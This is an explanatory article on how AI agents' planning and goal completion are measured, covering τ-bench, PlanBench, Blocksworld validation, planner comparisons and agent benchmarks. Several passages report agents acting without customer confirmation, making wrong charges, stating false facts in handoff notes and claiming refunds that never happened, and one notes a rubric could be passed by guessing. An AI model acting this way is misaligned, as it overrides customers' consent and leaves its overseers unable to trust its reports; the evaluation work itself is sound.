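# Measuring how well language models turn goals into actions

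## What is being measured when a model is given a goal?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. When connected to other software, it can also search a database, run code, send a message or move money. People can then give it a goal instead of a question, and it has to find the steps and carry them out. Researchers score such systems in many ways, including whether the plan was right, whether the system reached the goal, how often it does so and what it costs. Even a single attempt can score well on one measure and poorly on another. The methods are still new. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

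### A refund in the language of planning

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to return a water bottle and get $54.04 back, and an AI system has to handle the request under the shop's written rules. This is a simplified task from *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for customer service. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the shop's rules. The system must find the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given an account number. Before changing anything in the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. It may hand the customer to a human only if the request is outside what it can do.

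The *state* is the situation at a given moment, as far as it matters to the task. In τ-bench, that is mostly the contents of the shop's database. An *action* is anything the system can do, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or writing to the customer, and some actions change the state. The *goal* is a set of acceptable end states. It is usually written as a condition, and every state that meets the condition counts, as *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) explains. For a refund, the condition might be that $54.04 has gone back to the card used for payment and nothing else in the database has changed. If the shop also allowed store credit, the set would be larger. Yao and colleagues wrote their customers' instructions so that only one final database is right, which lets a program grade the result.

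A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which a function f gives the next state for each state and action. Starting from s₀, each action aᵢ must be admissible in the current state sᵢ₋₁ and produces the next state, sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The last state must belong to the goal set. In the refund example, a valid plan is to find the account, fetch the order, list the details, get confirmation, and then issue the refund.

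Whether a plan is valid without the customer's agreement depends on how the problem is written down. The plan fails at its last step if the state includes the fact "the customer has agreed" and the refund action requires it, but it is valid if the state is only the database. τ-bench enforces some requirements and not others. Its software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it will process a return that the customer never confirmed.

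A plan fixes the actions in advance, and the customer may upset it by asking for the money on a different card. A *policy* chooses each action from the current state and the goal, so it can react. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) contrasts the two and requires a correct policy to work on every problem in a given family, where a plan solves only one. (Customer-service benchmarks also use "policy" for the company's written rules, which is a different thing.)

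There is no agreed definition of an *agent*. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and a definition from Anthropic, another AI developer, that stresses the model's control over its own process. For measurement, it is enough to define an agent as a language model connected to an environment in which it takes actions and receives observations. An observation is whatever the environment returns, such as an order's details, an error message or the customer's reply. The *trajectory* is the full record of actions and observations in one attempt.

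The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software between the model and the environment. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions and turns its text into actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, so better tools alone can raise a score. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* describes holding the harness fixed when comparing models as a remedy. Doing this thoroughly is expensive. One project that tested models in combination with different harnesses and benchmarks needed 21,730 attempts and about $40,000.

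### One attempt, several grades

Suppose the agent first writes the four-step plan above. It then finds the account, reads six of the customer's other orders before reaching the right one, and issues the refund without waiting for confirmation. Somebody reruns the task three times, and in one rerun the refund goes to the wrong card.

The plan was correct. The original attempt also reached the correct end state, because the right sum reached the right card, but its steps broke a rule. It was inefficient, since six of the look-ups served no purpose. Consistency across the four attempts was mediocre, at three out of four. Grading the agent's closing message would be a mistake, because the agent can write "Your refund is on its way" when the database contains no refund.

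τ-bench awards 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that processes a return without the user's confirmation can still earn full marks. Yao and colleagues recognized this problem but kept the rule because a program can apply it quickly without human judgement, and because the tasks were hard enough for 2024 models even with this flaw.

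*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested how much this matters by running three models from 2025 on τ-bench, four times per task. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, then checked the transcripts for forbidden actions, false statements about the rules or the data, claims that did not match what the agent had done, and wishes or questions that the agent had ignored. The results for the shop tasks were as follows.

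| Measure | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met the benchmark's success test | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| The same, with no violation found | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Tasks on which all four attempts succeeded | 58% | 31% | 46% |
| Average time per task | 124 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Average tokens (pieces of text processed) per task | 71,200 | 69,600 | 89,200 |

Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the benchmark's own scoring, but lower when attempts with a violation are disqualified. GPT-5 leads under both scoring methods but takes about four times as long. Across the shop tasks and a parallel set of airline tasks, 27% to 78% of successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model. In one airline case, GPT-5 read a record that listed the customer as a regular member, then wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human colleague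 taking over. The attempt still received full marks because the database had not changed.

The exact percentages call for some caution. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models under test. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 124, so false alarms were rare, but checking only flagged cases doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Their rule also disqualifies an attempt for a single violation, whether it is a misstatement about baggage or an unauthorized payment. Still, the violations are not all trivial. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports, from a reading of transcripts, that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench across all the models its researchers examined.

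Grading the steps is also difficult, because a goal can have many valid plans. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe an agent that had to cancel two conflicting reservations out of seven. It cancelled the right two and received full marks for the outcome. Their own grading tool, which uses a language model to predict the steps a task needs, gave it 85 out of 100. The tool faulted the agent for breaking the airline's instructions, for example by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and for not fetching the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Sharma and colleagues defend the second criticism because tool calls can fail silently. That is sensible, but the step came from a predicted plan, and an agent can depart from one plan without making a mistake.

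Grading by the end state can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's rules that served the customer better than the expected answer.

One response is to grade several things at once. Anthropic sketches a refund task in which the database must show a closed ticket and a processed refund, and the trajectory must include an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. The conversation may last no more than ten turns, and an LLM judge rates how clearly the agent explained the outcome. The evaluator must still decide whether an attempt has to pass every check or only reach a weighted total, and that choice can change which agent ranks first. Many benchmarks grade less than this, and *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) lists cost-efficiency, safety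 and robustness among the things the field still measures poorly.

### Planning, acting and using one's abilities

Many planning tests don't let the model act. The examiner supplies the rules and the starting situation, asks for a list of steps, and checks the list, using a program if the problem is written in a formal language. This measures whether the model can write a correct plan.

Whether a model reaches a goal when it must act is a separate question from whether it can write a plan, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other. The agent in τ-bench cannot see the database and learns about it one query at a time, while another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently on each run. A model might write a faultless plan and then misread an order number, or it might be unable to write the whole plan in advance but still complete the refund by responding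 sensibly to each reply.

A model given a goal may also fail to use abilities it has. Suppose an agent can find accounts, read orders and issue refunds almost without error in separate tests, but when given the whole task, it apologizes and transfers the customer to a human. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for this failure. Evaluators distinguish *competence*, what a system can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, keeps the two kinds of test separate. It warns that a test may underestimate a model whose abilities do not show under default settings. Evaluators therefore use *elicitation*, adjusting the prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do. The guidance tells them to do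 this on different tasks from the ones they report, because otherwise they may only be fitting the settings to the test.

A genuine success shows that the agent was able to do the task at least once, but a failure is harder to interpret. The agent might have lacked the ability, had the ability and not used it, or been hampered by a badly described tool in its harness. Measures of *goal-directedness* try to separate the first two explanations by comparing what a model achieved with what its separately tested abilities would have allowed.

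### What makes a measure good

A good measure is repeatable. The usual word for this is *reliability*, which causes confusion because it has two meanings. Specialists in testing call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. Engineers use the word for a thing's ability "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions, as defined in the international standard that Princeton University cites.

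An agent's score can be reliable even when the agent is not. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 50 tasks, the number in τ-bench's airline set. The score from a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the agent could easily score 64% on one run and 76% on the next. Averaging 20 runs cuts the standard deviation to about 1.5 points, but the agent remains as erratic as before. A second agent that solves the same 35 tasks every time and fails the other 15 also scores 70%, but its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

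*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such agents by their outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The erratic agent gets 0.16 and the predictable one gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

A repeatable measure can still be wrong, because a wrong answer key produces the same wrong grade every time. A measure also needs *construct validity*, which means that it measures the ability it is said to measure. If every customer in the shop's test deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets full marks, and the test has measured its willingness to give refunds. Anthropic advises including cases where the behaviour should not occur, which here means customers whom the agent should refuse. Two narrower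 requirements are task validity, which means that only the intended ability can solve the task, and outcome validity, which means that the grader marks a success exactly when the agent has solved it.

A measure should also predict something outside the test, which evaluators call *external validity*. The shop wants to know whether an agent that scores 90% will make fewer wrong refunds to real customers than one that scores 80%. Answering this requires comparing the scores with what happens later, however carefully the test was designed. τ-bench's customers are simulated, and their instructions leave only one right outcome, which isn't guaranteed with real customers.

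The terms "construct" and "validity" come from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, which also developed ways to estimate how hard each test item is. A 2026 NIST report used statistical models to make such estimates for three benchmarks and 22 language models. The automatic pass-or-fail check comes from software testing. Much of the vocabulary of policies and rewards comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Planning is closely related, but *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that in planning, reaching the goal is most often the only reward. Automated planning goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 system, and later gained a common formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), for stating actions, starting states and goals. When a problem is written in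 PDDL, a program can check a plan before anyone carries it out.

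## Is the plan correct, and is it a good one?

Whether the refund plan was valid depended on how someone had defined the problem, so planning researchers define problems in full. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard form, a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩ that lists the states, the actions, the function γ that gives the next state after an action, the starting state and the goal states. γ is a partial function, so some pairs of state and action have no next state. For example, nobody can refund an order that does not exist. An action is *applicable* in a state if γ gives a next state for that pair.

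A plan is *executable* if each action is applicable when it is reached, and *valid* if it also ends in a goal state. A valid plan is *optimal* if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. When all actions have the same cost, this means no valid plan is shorter. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, measured all three properties on easy, solvable workflow problems. The open model Llama-3.1-405B wrote executable plans for 91% of them, valid plans for 85% and optimal plans for 69%.

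### Three blocks

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy domain. A robot hand rearranges blocks, one at a time, with four actions.

| Action | What must hold beforehand | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| unstack x y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, nothing is on y |
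| stack x y | the hand holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the hand is empty |

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) works through a small example. Block c is on block a, block b is alone on the table, and the goal is to get b onto c.

The open model Gemma 4 26B proposed *pick-up c, stack c a, stack b c, stack a b*. The first action breaks a precondition, because pick-up works only on blocks on the table and c is on a. The model should have used "unstack". The plan would still fail with that correction, because it later stacks b on c without ever picking b up.

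The plan *unstack c a, stack c a, pick-up b, stack b c* is valid but wasteful. The first two steps take c off a and put it back, which restores the starting state. The last two steps, *pick-up b, stack b c*, reach the goal on their own and form the optimal plan. One step can't be enough, because the only actions applicable at the start are picking up b and unstacking c, and neither puts b on c.

L\* is the length of a shortest valid plan, here 2, and |π| is the length of the plan under test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score a valid plan as L\*/|π|, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the wasteful plan and 2/2 = 1 for the optimal one. An invalid plan gets 0. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports the *optimality gap*, (|π| − L\*)/L\*. The wasteful plan has a gap of (4 − 2)/2 = 1, meaning it is 100% longer than necessary,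 and the optimal plan has a gap of 0.

For a valid plan, the score equals 1/(1 + gap), so either can be calculated from the other. Their averages can look very different, because the gap exists only for valid plans, while unsolved problems score zero. A model that solves one problem in ten, and solves it optimally, has an average gap of zero but an average score of 0.1.

### Checking a plan by machine

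VAL, a validator that the International Planning Competition was using by 2003, checks plans much as the example did. It reads the PDDL description of the task and starts from s₀. For each action in turn, it tests whether the current state meets the action's preconditions. If it does, VAL applies the action's effects to get the next state. If not, the plan fails, and VAL reports the step and the unmet preconditions. After the last action, it tests whether the final state meets the goal. VAL goes through the plan only once, and it accepts any valid plan, including one that the test's designers never thought of.

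Text similarity works much less well. Armony and colleagues compared Gemma's plan with the most similar of five valid plans and gave it 0.40 out of 1, although the hand cannot carry out even the plan's first step. They measured similarity because pass-or-fail grading gives a near miss and a hopeless plan the same score. But they also compute the share of a plan that runs before the first violation, which is a simpler way to grade failures, needs no reference plan, and gives Gemma's plan a zero.

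An LLM judge, unlike VAL, can grade the same answer differently each time. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers from GPT-5.4 three times. The success rate varied between gradings by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks, and by up to 12 points on one task. They also point out that a judge that cannot solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution.

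But VAL needs a complete formal model of the task. Usually nobody has written one for a website or an office computer, so evaluators there check the end state instead. Even with a formal model, VAL may not support every feature of the language. Kang had to check plans with a planner for this reason.

The other weak point is the software that turns a model's text into formal actions before VAL checks them. Armony and colleagues gave models from 2026 a set of Blocksworld problems in several formats. Every plan from GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro was valid when the problems were written in PDDL. But when the problems were in ordinary language with one worked example, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 all scored zero, and several of their other averages agreed to two decimal places. Models from three companies are unlikely to fail so identically, so a fault in the prompts or the parsing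 seems a better explanation than an inability to solve the problems.

### PlanBench and the renamed domains

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, made this kind of checking standard for language models. Its problems are small and come from classical planning, mainly Blocksworld and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane). The Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and no optimal plan is longer than 16 steps. Models of the time wrote plans that looked plausible but failed validation.

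They did worse still on the "mystery" versions, in which unrelated words replace the names of actions and objects. The rules stay the same, so a classical planner performs exactly as before because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. If a language model does much worse, it was relying on those meanings. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, from the same research group, concluded in a 2024 paper that language models "can't plan, but can help planning" when other software checks their work.

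Models trained to reason at length before answering began to do better. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from five domains. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all but two problems. The share of planned steps that could be carried out ranged from 73.4% for o1 to 13.9% for Llama 405B. Goebel and Zips could not tell whether success in the well-known domains came from reasoning or from recall.

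Some newer models solve nearly all of the mystery problems. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on mystery Blocksworld, while GPT-5.4 scored 33%. An LLM judge did the grading, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the models is far larger than the variation in the judge's grading. When GPT-5.4 translated the problem into PDDL and left the search to a planner, its score rose to 100%.

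### Frontier models against classical planners

By this point PlanBench's problems were too small to measure the best models' progress. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, built a much harder test and later ran it on a 2026 model. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the answer.

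The main baseline was LAMA, a classical planner common in earlier studies. LAMA searches through possible states, guided by estimates of how far each is from the goal, and is built to find a valid plan quickly, though not necessarily the shortest. The test also included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which both won tracks of the 2023 competition. Every planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings.

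| Planner or model | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's models have improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205, although the GPT-5 version is dated only four months after the GPT-4.1 version. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement to its training on problems that require reasoning. The models can also produce long plans that are correct. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator that had to deliver its passengers.

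Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied widely between domains. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. It solved only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and LAMA 34. Gemini did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. The planners also run on a single processor core, often for a few seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. Still, one can no longer claim that language models cannot plan for problems of this kind.

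### What renaming can show about memory

Every reasoning model in the table solved fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names, with drops ranging from about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 41% for DeepSeek-R1. The names therefore helped, but not necessarily because the models had memorized the domains. Names such as "truck" and "drive" are informative even in a domain that a model has never seen. Random strings also take more work to reason about. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

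A small drop doesn't rule out memory either, because renaming leaves the structure of the rules intact. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro exposes and found that the model often recognized the original domain despite the new names. For instance, it identified the puzzle game Sokoban from the way objects moved on a grid. It consistently recognized four of the eight domains and never named the other four.

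This allows a rough test. If the results depended on recognizing the domain, the model should have held up better in the domains it recognized. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is evidence against recall of a named domain explaining the score. But a model can use a familiar method without naming its source, and all eight domains were public. Generating new tasks rules out memorized answers but not memorized methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch.

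Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a graph-editing puzzle, in which blocks become nodes, the table becomes a root node, and the hand becomes a node that can hold one link at a time. Across three problem sets, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 43 of 124 problems in the original form and 41 in the graph form, though not always the same ones. Its ability evidently did not depend on the vocabulary of blocks and towers.

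### Success against the optimality gap

The habit of putting every block on the table produces valid plans, but often long ones. Bohnet and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models can find short plans. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems of growing size and compared it with two baselines, LAMA and A\*, which each had 60 seconds per problem. A\* is a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes.

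For most of the problems a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Let T be the set of blocks that must form the goal tower, and let depth(b) be the number of blocks on top of block b. Moving an obstacle to the table takes two actions, and so does placing a goal block, except for the one at the base, which stays where it is. The shortest plan therefore has length

L\* = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1), with the sum over all b in T.

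In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put b3, which has seven blocks on top of it, onto b16, which has three. The formula gives 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 steps, and Gemini found a plan of that length.

| Problem set | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Of these, optimal | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block, ever taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| One goal block in each of ever more towers | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
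| Two goal blocks in each of ever more towers | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Height, number of towers and goals all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

A\* solved at most one of the 174 problems. Gemini solved 61, of which 43 optimally, against 24 for LAMA. Bohnet and colleagues describe the model as following the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". This is fair for two of the four sets, provided one looks only at the problems that it solved. If failures count as zero, its average score L\*/|π| over all 174 problems cannot exceed about 0.35. (The paper's text also puts success on the second and third sets at about 58%, which does not match its own problem-by-problem results of 14 out of 43 and 18 out of 50.)

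Gemini's plans were sometimes much longer than necessary. With one goal block in each of 34 towers, its plan took 456 steps, 70% more than the 268 required. On the problems with two goal blocks per tower, only LAMA's plans were optimal at eight and ten towers. At 12 towers, Gemini's plan was shorter than LAMA's, at 182 steps compared with 260, but the optimum was 152.

The design of the problems helps explain this pattern. Each tower had at most one goal block, so a planner could clear the goal blocks one tower at a time and then stack them. A short program written for Blocksworld could do the same. LAMA and A\* are general planners that search without this shortcut, and there are too many possible states for them to search within a minute. Gemini either had already learned the shortcut or worked it out. When two goal blocks shared a tower and the shortcut no longer gave the shortest plan,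 the share of problems Gemini solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. The comparison therefore shows that a language model can make valuable use of structure that general search misses, but not that it is better at optimal planning in general.

### Planning first or acting step by step

In all these tests the model produced a finished plan. In October 2026 Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared producing a finished plan with acting, using the same tasks and rules for both. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language and hid the PDDL models from the systems under test. Three of the five domains were classical, and the other two, assigning network traffic to servers and hospital patients to beds, were new. Forty tasks had a solution, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 steps, and ten had none.

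In the *offline* version, the model had to return a whole plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the *online* version, it used some tools to inspect the situation and others to change it. An inapplicable action ended the attempt, because it could be unsafe or illegal in real use. The tests covered four models, six ways of prompting offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

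It might seem that acting should be harder, but here it never has to be. The proof constructs an agent that copies an offline planner:

1. The agent makes four inspection calls, which together reveal everything in the written description.
2. It runs the offline planner internally and gets a plan, or the verdict that none exists.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then submits, or submits the verdict.

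The environment is deterministic and starts in the same state that the offline planner assumed, so a plan that is valid offline also reaches the goal online. An agent needs 4 + |π| + 1 calls to carry out a plan of |π| steps. Its budget is three times the length of the shortest plan or 20 calls, whichever is larger, so a 10-step optimal plan uses 15 of 30 calls. All the successful offline plans fit within this budget. The environment therefore doesn't explain why an agent would do worse than the same model did offline.

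All four models did worse online than offline. GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) offline. The best online result, also from GPT-4o, was 16 of 40 (40%). Under every agent design, inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure.

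This lack of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the offline planners did not check anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly by instructing an agent to write out the whole plan first. The proof assumes that a few calls reveal the entire situation and that nothing else changes it, so its guarantee does not cover a customer-service agent that learns the facts one query at a time from a customer who may change their mind.

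The test used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from the summer of 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Goebel and Zips date Gemini 2.0 Flash to December 2024, so the models were around two years old when the test appeared. None was a reasoning model. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods and agent designs under test were invented for models of that type. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved only 20 of the 360 competition tasks, and GPT-5 solved ten times as many. The drop from 78% to 40% is good evidence that writing a plan and acting are different skills to measure, but it doesn't show that a current model would drop as much. The 78% also can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68%, which was on far larger problems.

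For these older models too, the main difficulty was producing valid plans rather than short ones. Of their valid offline plans, 83% were optimal. The two new domains were not systematically harder than the classical ones, which is modest evidence that familiarity with the classical domains did not account for most of the models' success.

### Recognizing that no plan exists

Some goals are impossible to reach, and an agent given one should say so. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower in which the blocks rest on one another in a circle. The systems recognized the problem in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. That figure overstates their ability, because 13 of the 22 offline successes came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. The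 systems wrongly claimed that a solvable task had no solution in only one of 1,440 attempts.

A test with only solvable tasks cannot show whether a system fails to recognize impossible ones, because a system that never gives up loses no points. In the online setting, when the agent failed to recognize that a task was impossible, about nine in ten of those attempts ended with it trying an inapplicable action.

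Kang found the same weakness in open models from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models have done better, but the available figures are old. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2024 that o1-preview identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable. Goebel and Zips found that its successor, o1, sometimes reasoned at length and then wrongly concluded that a problem had no solution. Fast Downward solved 91 of the 93 problems on the same test.

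## Did the agent reach the goal, and how far did it get if not?

When a task has no formal model for VAL to use, evaluators let the agent act and then examine the result. Depending on the task, they inspect a database or a computer's files, run tests on repaired software, compare the agent's answer with the known correct one, or check the result against a list of criteria.

### Checking the end state

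τ-bench checks the final database against a target state produced by a reference sequence of tool calls, as Keren, Calderon and colleagues explain in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). The agent doesn't have to follow that sequence, so many trajectories can be correct.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated bank in a benchmark called τ-Banking. The agent sees the customer's messages and the output of its tools. It starts with 14 tools and can search 698 internal documents, which contain the bank's rules and mention 51 further tools. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it, so an agent that freezes the card fails.

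In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single attempt. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the right documents at the start, the best result was only 39.7%, so finding the documents was just part of the difficulty. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, later reported about 63 percentage points of remaining headroom, which implies a best score of about 37%. Some models have nearly reached the ceiling on the older tasks in the τ-bench family, where Keren and colleagues report 82% to 94% for Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the domain.

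The same method works for a whole computer. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the original OSWorld, in which the agent receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard of a virtual machine. When the agent stops, a script inspects the machine's final state. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original.

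In one of these tasks, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and get employee details from an earlier report. A new email changes the situation while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another language model. The grader then checks the final state against a list of conditions, an average of 27 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark, but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks in June 2026.

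### Running hidden tests

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so comparing final files is a poor way to grade software repair. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, tests what the repaired program does. The agent receives a real problem report from the code-sharing site GitHub, the project's full code, and a container (an isolated software environment) to run it in. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. The repaired program must pass tests that failed until the original programmers fixed the problem, as well as tests that passed all along.

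Suppose the shop's software drops the cents from refunds. One test would check that a refund of $54.04 comes out as $54.04, and others that exchanges and cancellations still work. Any fix with the right behaviour passes, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to check. They can also be too narrow, for instance by requiring a particular error message that wasn't in the problem report. Yehudai and colleagues describe how researchers found overly specific and unrelated tests in SWE-bench, which led to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked.

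Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0 in September 2026, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Matching answers and applying rubrics

Some tasks end with an answer and leave nothing in a database to inspect. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) grades such tasks by string matching, which is cheap and needs no LLM judge. Agents in its tests solved about 24% of the tasks, and people about 69%. String matching needs a short answer with one accepted form, and it can miss what a message means. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench checks the agent's messages by looking for an exact substring. If the required string were "54.04", a message refusing to refund $54.04 would pass this check, and only the database would reveal the failure.

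A rubric combines several checks. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, wrote one for each of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications, which imitate services such as Slack and Dropbox. The agent sees each page as a structured list of its elements, a screenshot or both. It can click, type and navigate, for up to 50 browser actions. In one task it has to read a project's chat history and record a changed meeting date in a new file. The rubric has four criteria:

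1. The agent viewed the chat history.
2. It typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name for a new file.
3. The file states that the client meeting moved to next Thursday.
4. A file with that name exists.

Programs check whatever they can from the application's data, the pages visited and the actions taken. If a criterion doesn't pass these checks, an LLM judge usually reads the trajectory and decides whether it was met. The attempt succeeds only if every criterion is met. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 62.3%, each in its own company's coding harness. The harness strongly affects the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 29.3% of the tasks in a simple browser harness and 48.0% in a coding harness.

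Because the first two criteria concern actions, an agent could produce the right result and still fail, for example if it learned the new date from a colleague's email and renamed an existing file. These criteria give some protection against guessing, though not always much. One task is to say whether a video shows any soldering. The judge accepted that an agent had watched the video because the agent had clicked on it and it was playing, so an agent could apparently have passed by clicking and guessing "yes". Kerboua and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 without its audio and video tools on 43 tasks chosen because they depend on audio or video. It still succeeded on 14.0% of them, compared with 48.8% with the tools.

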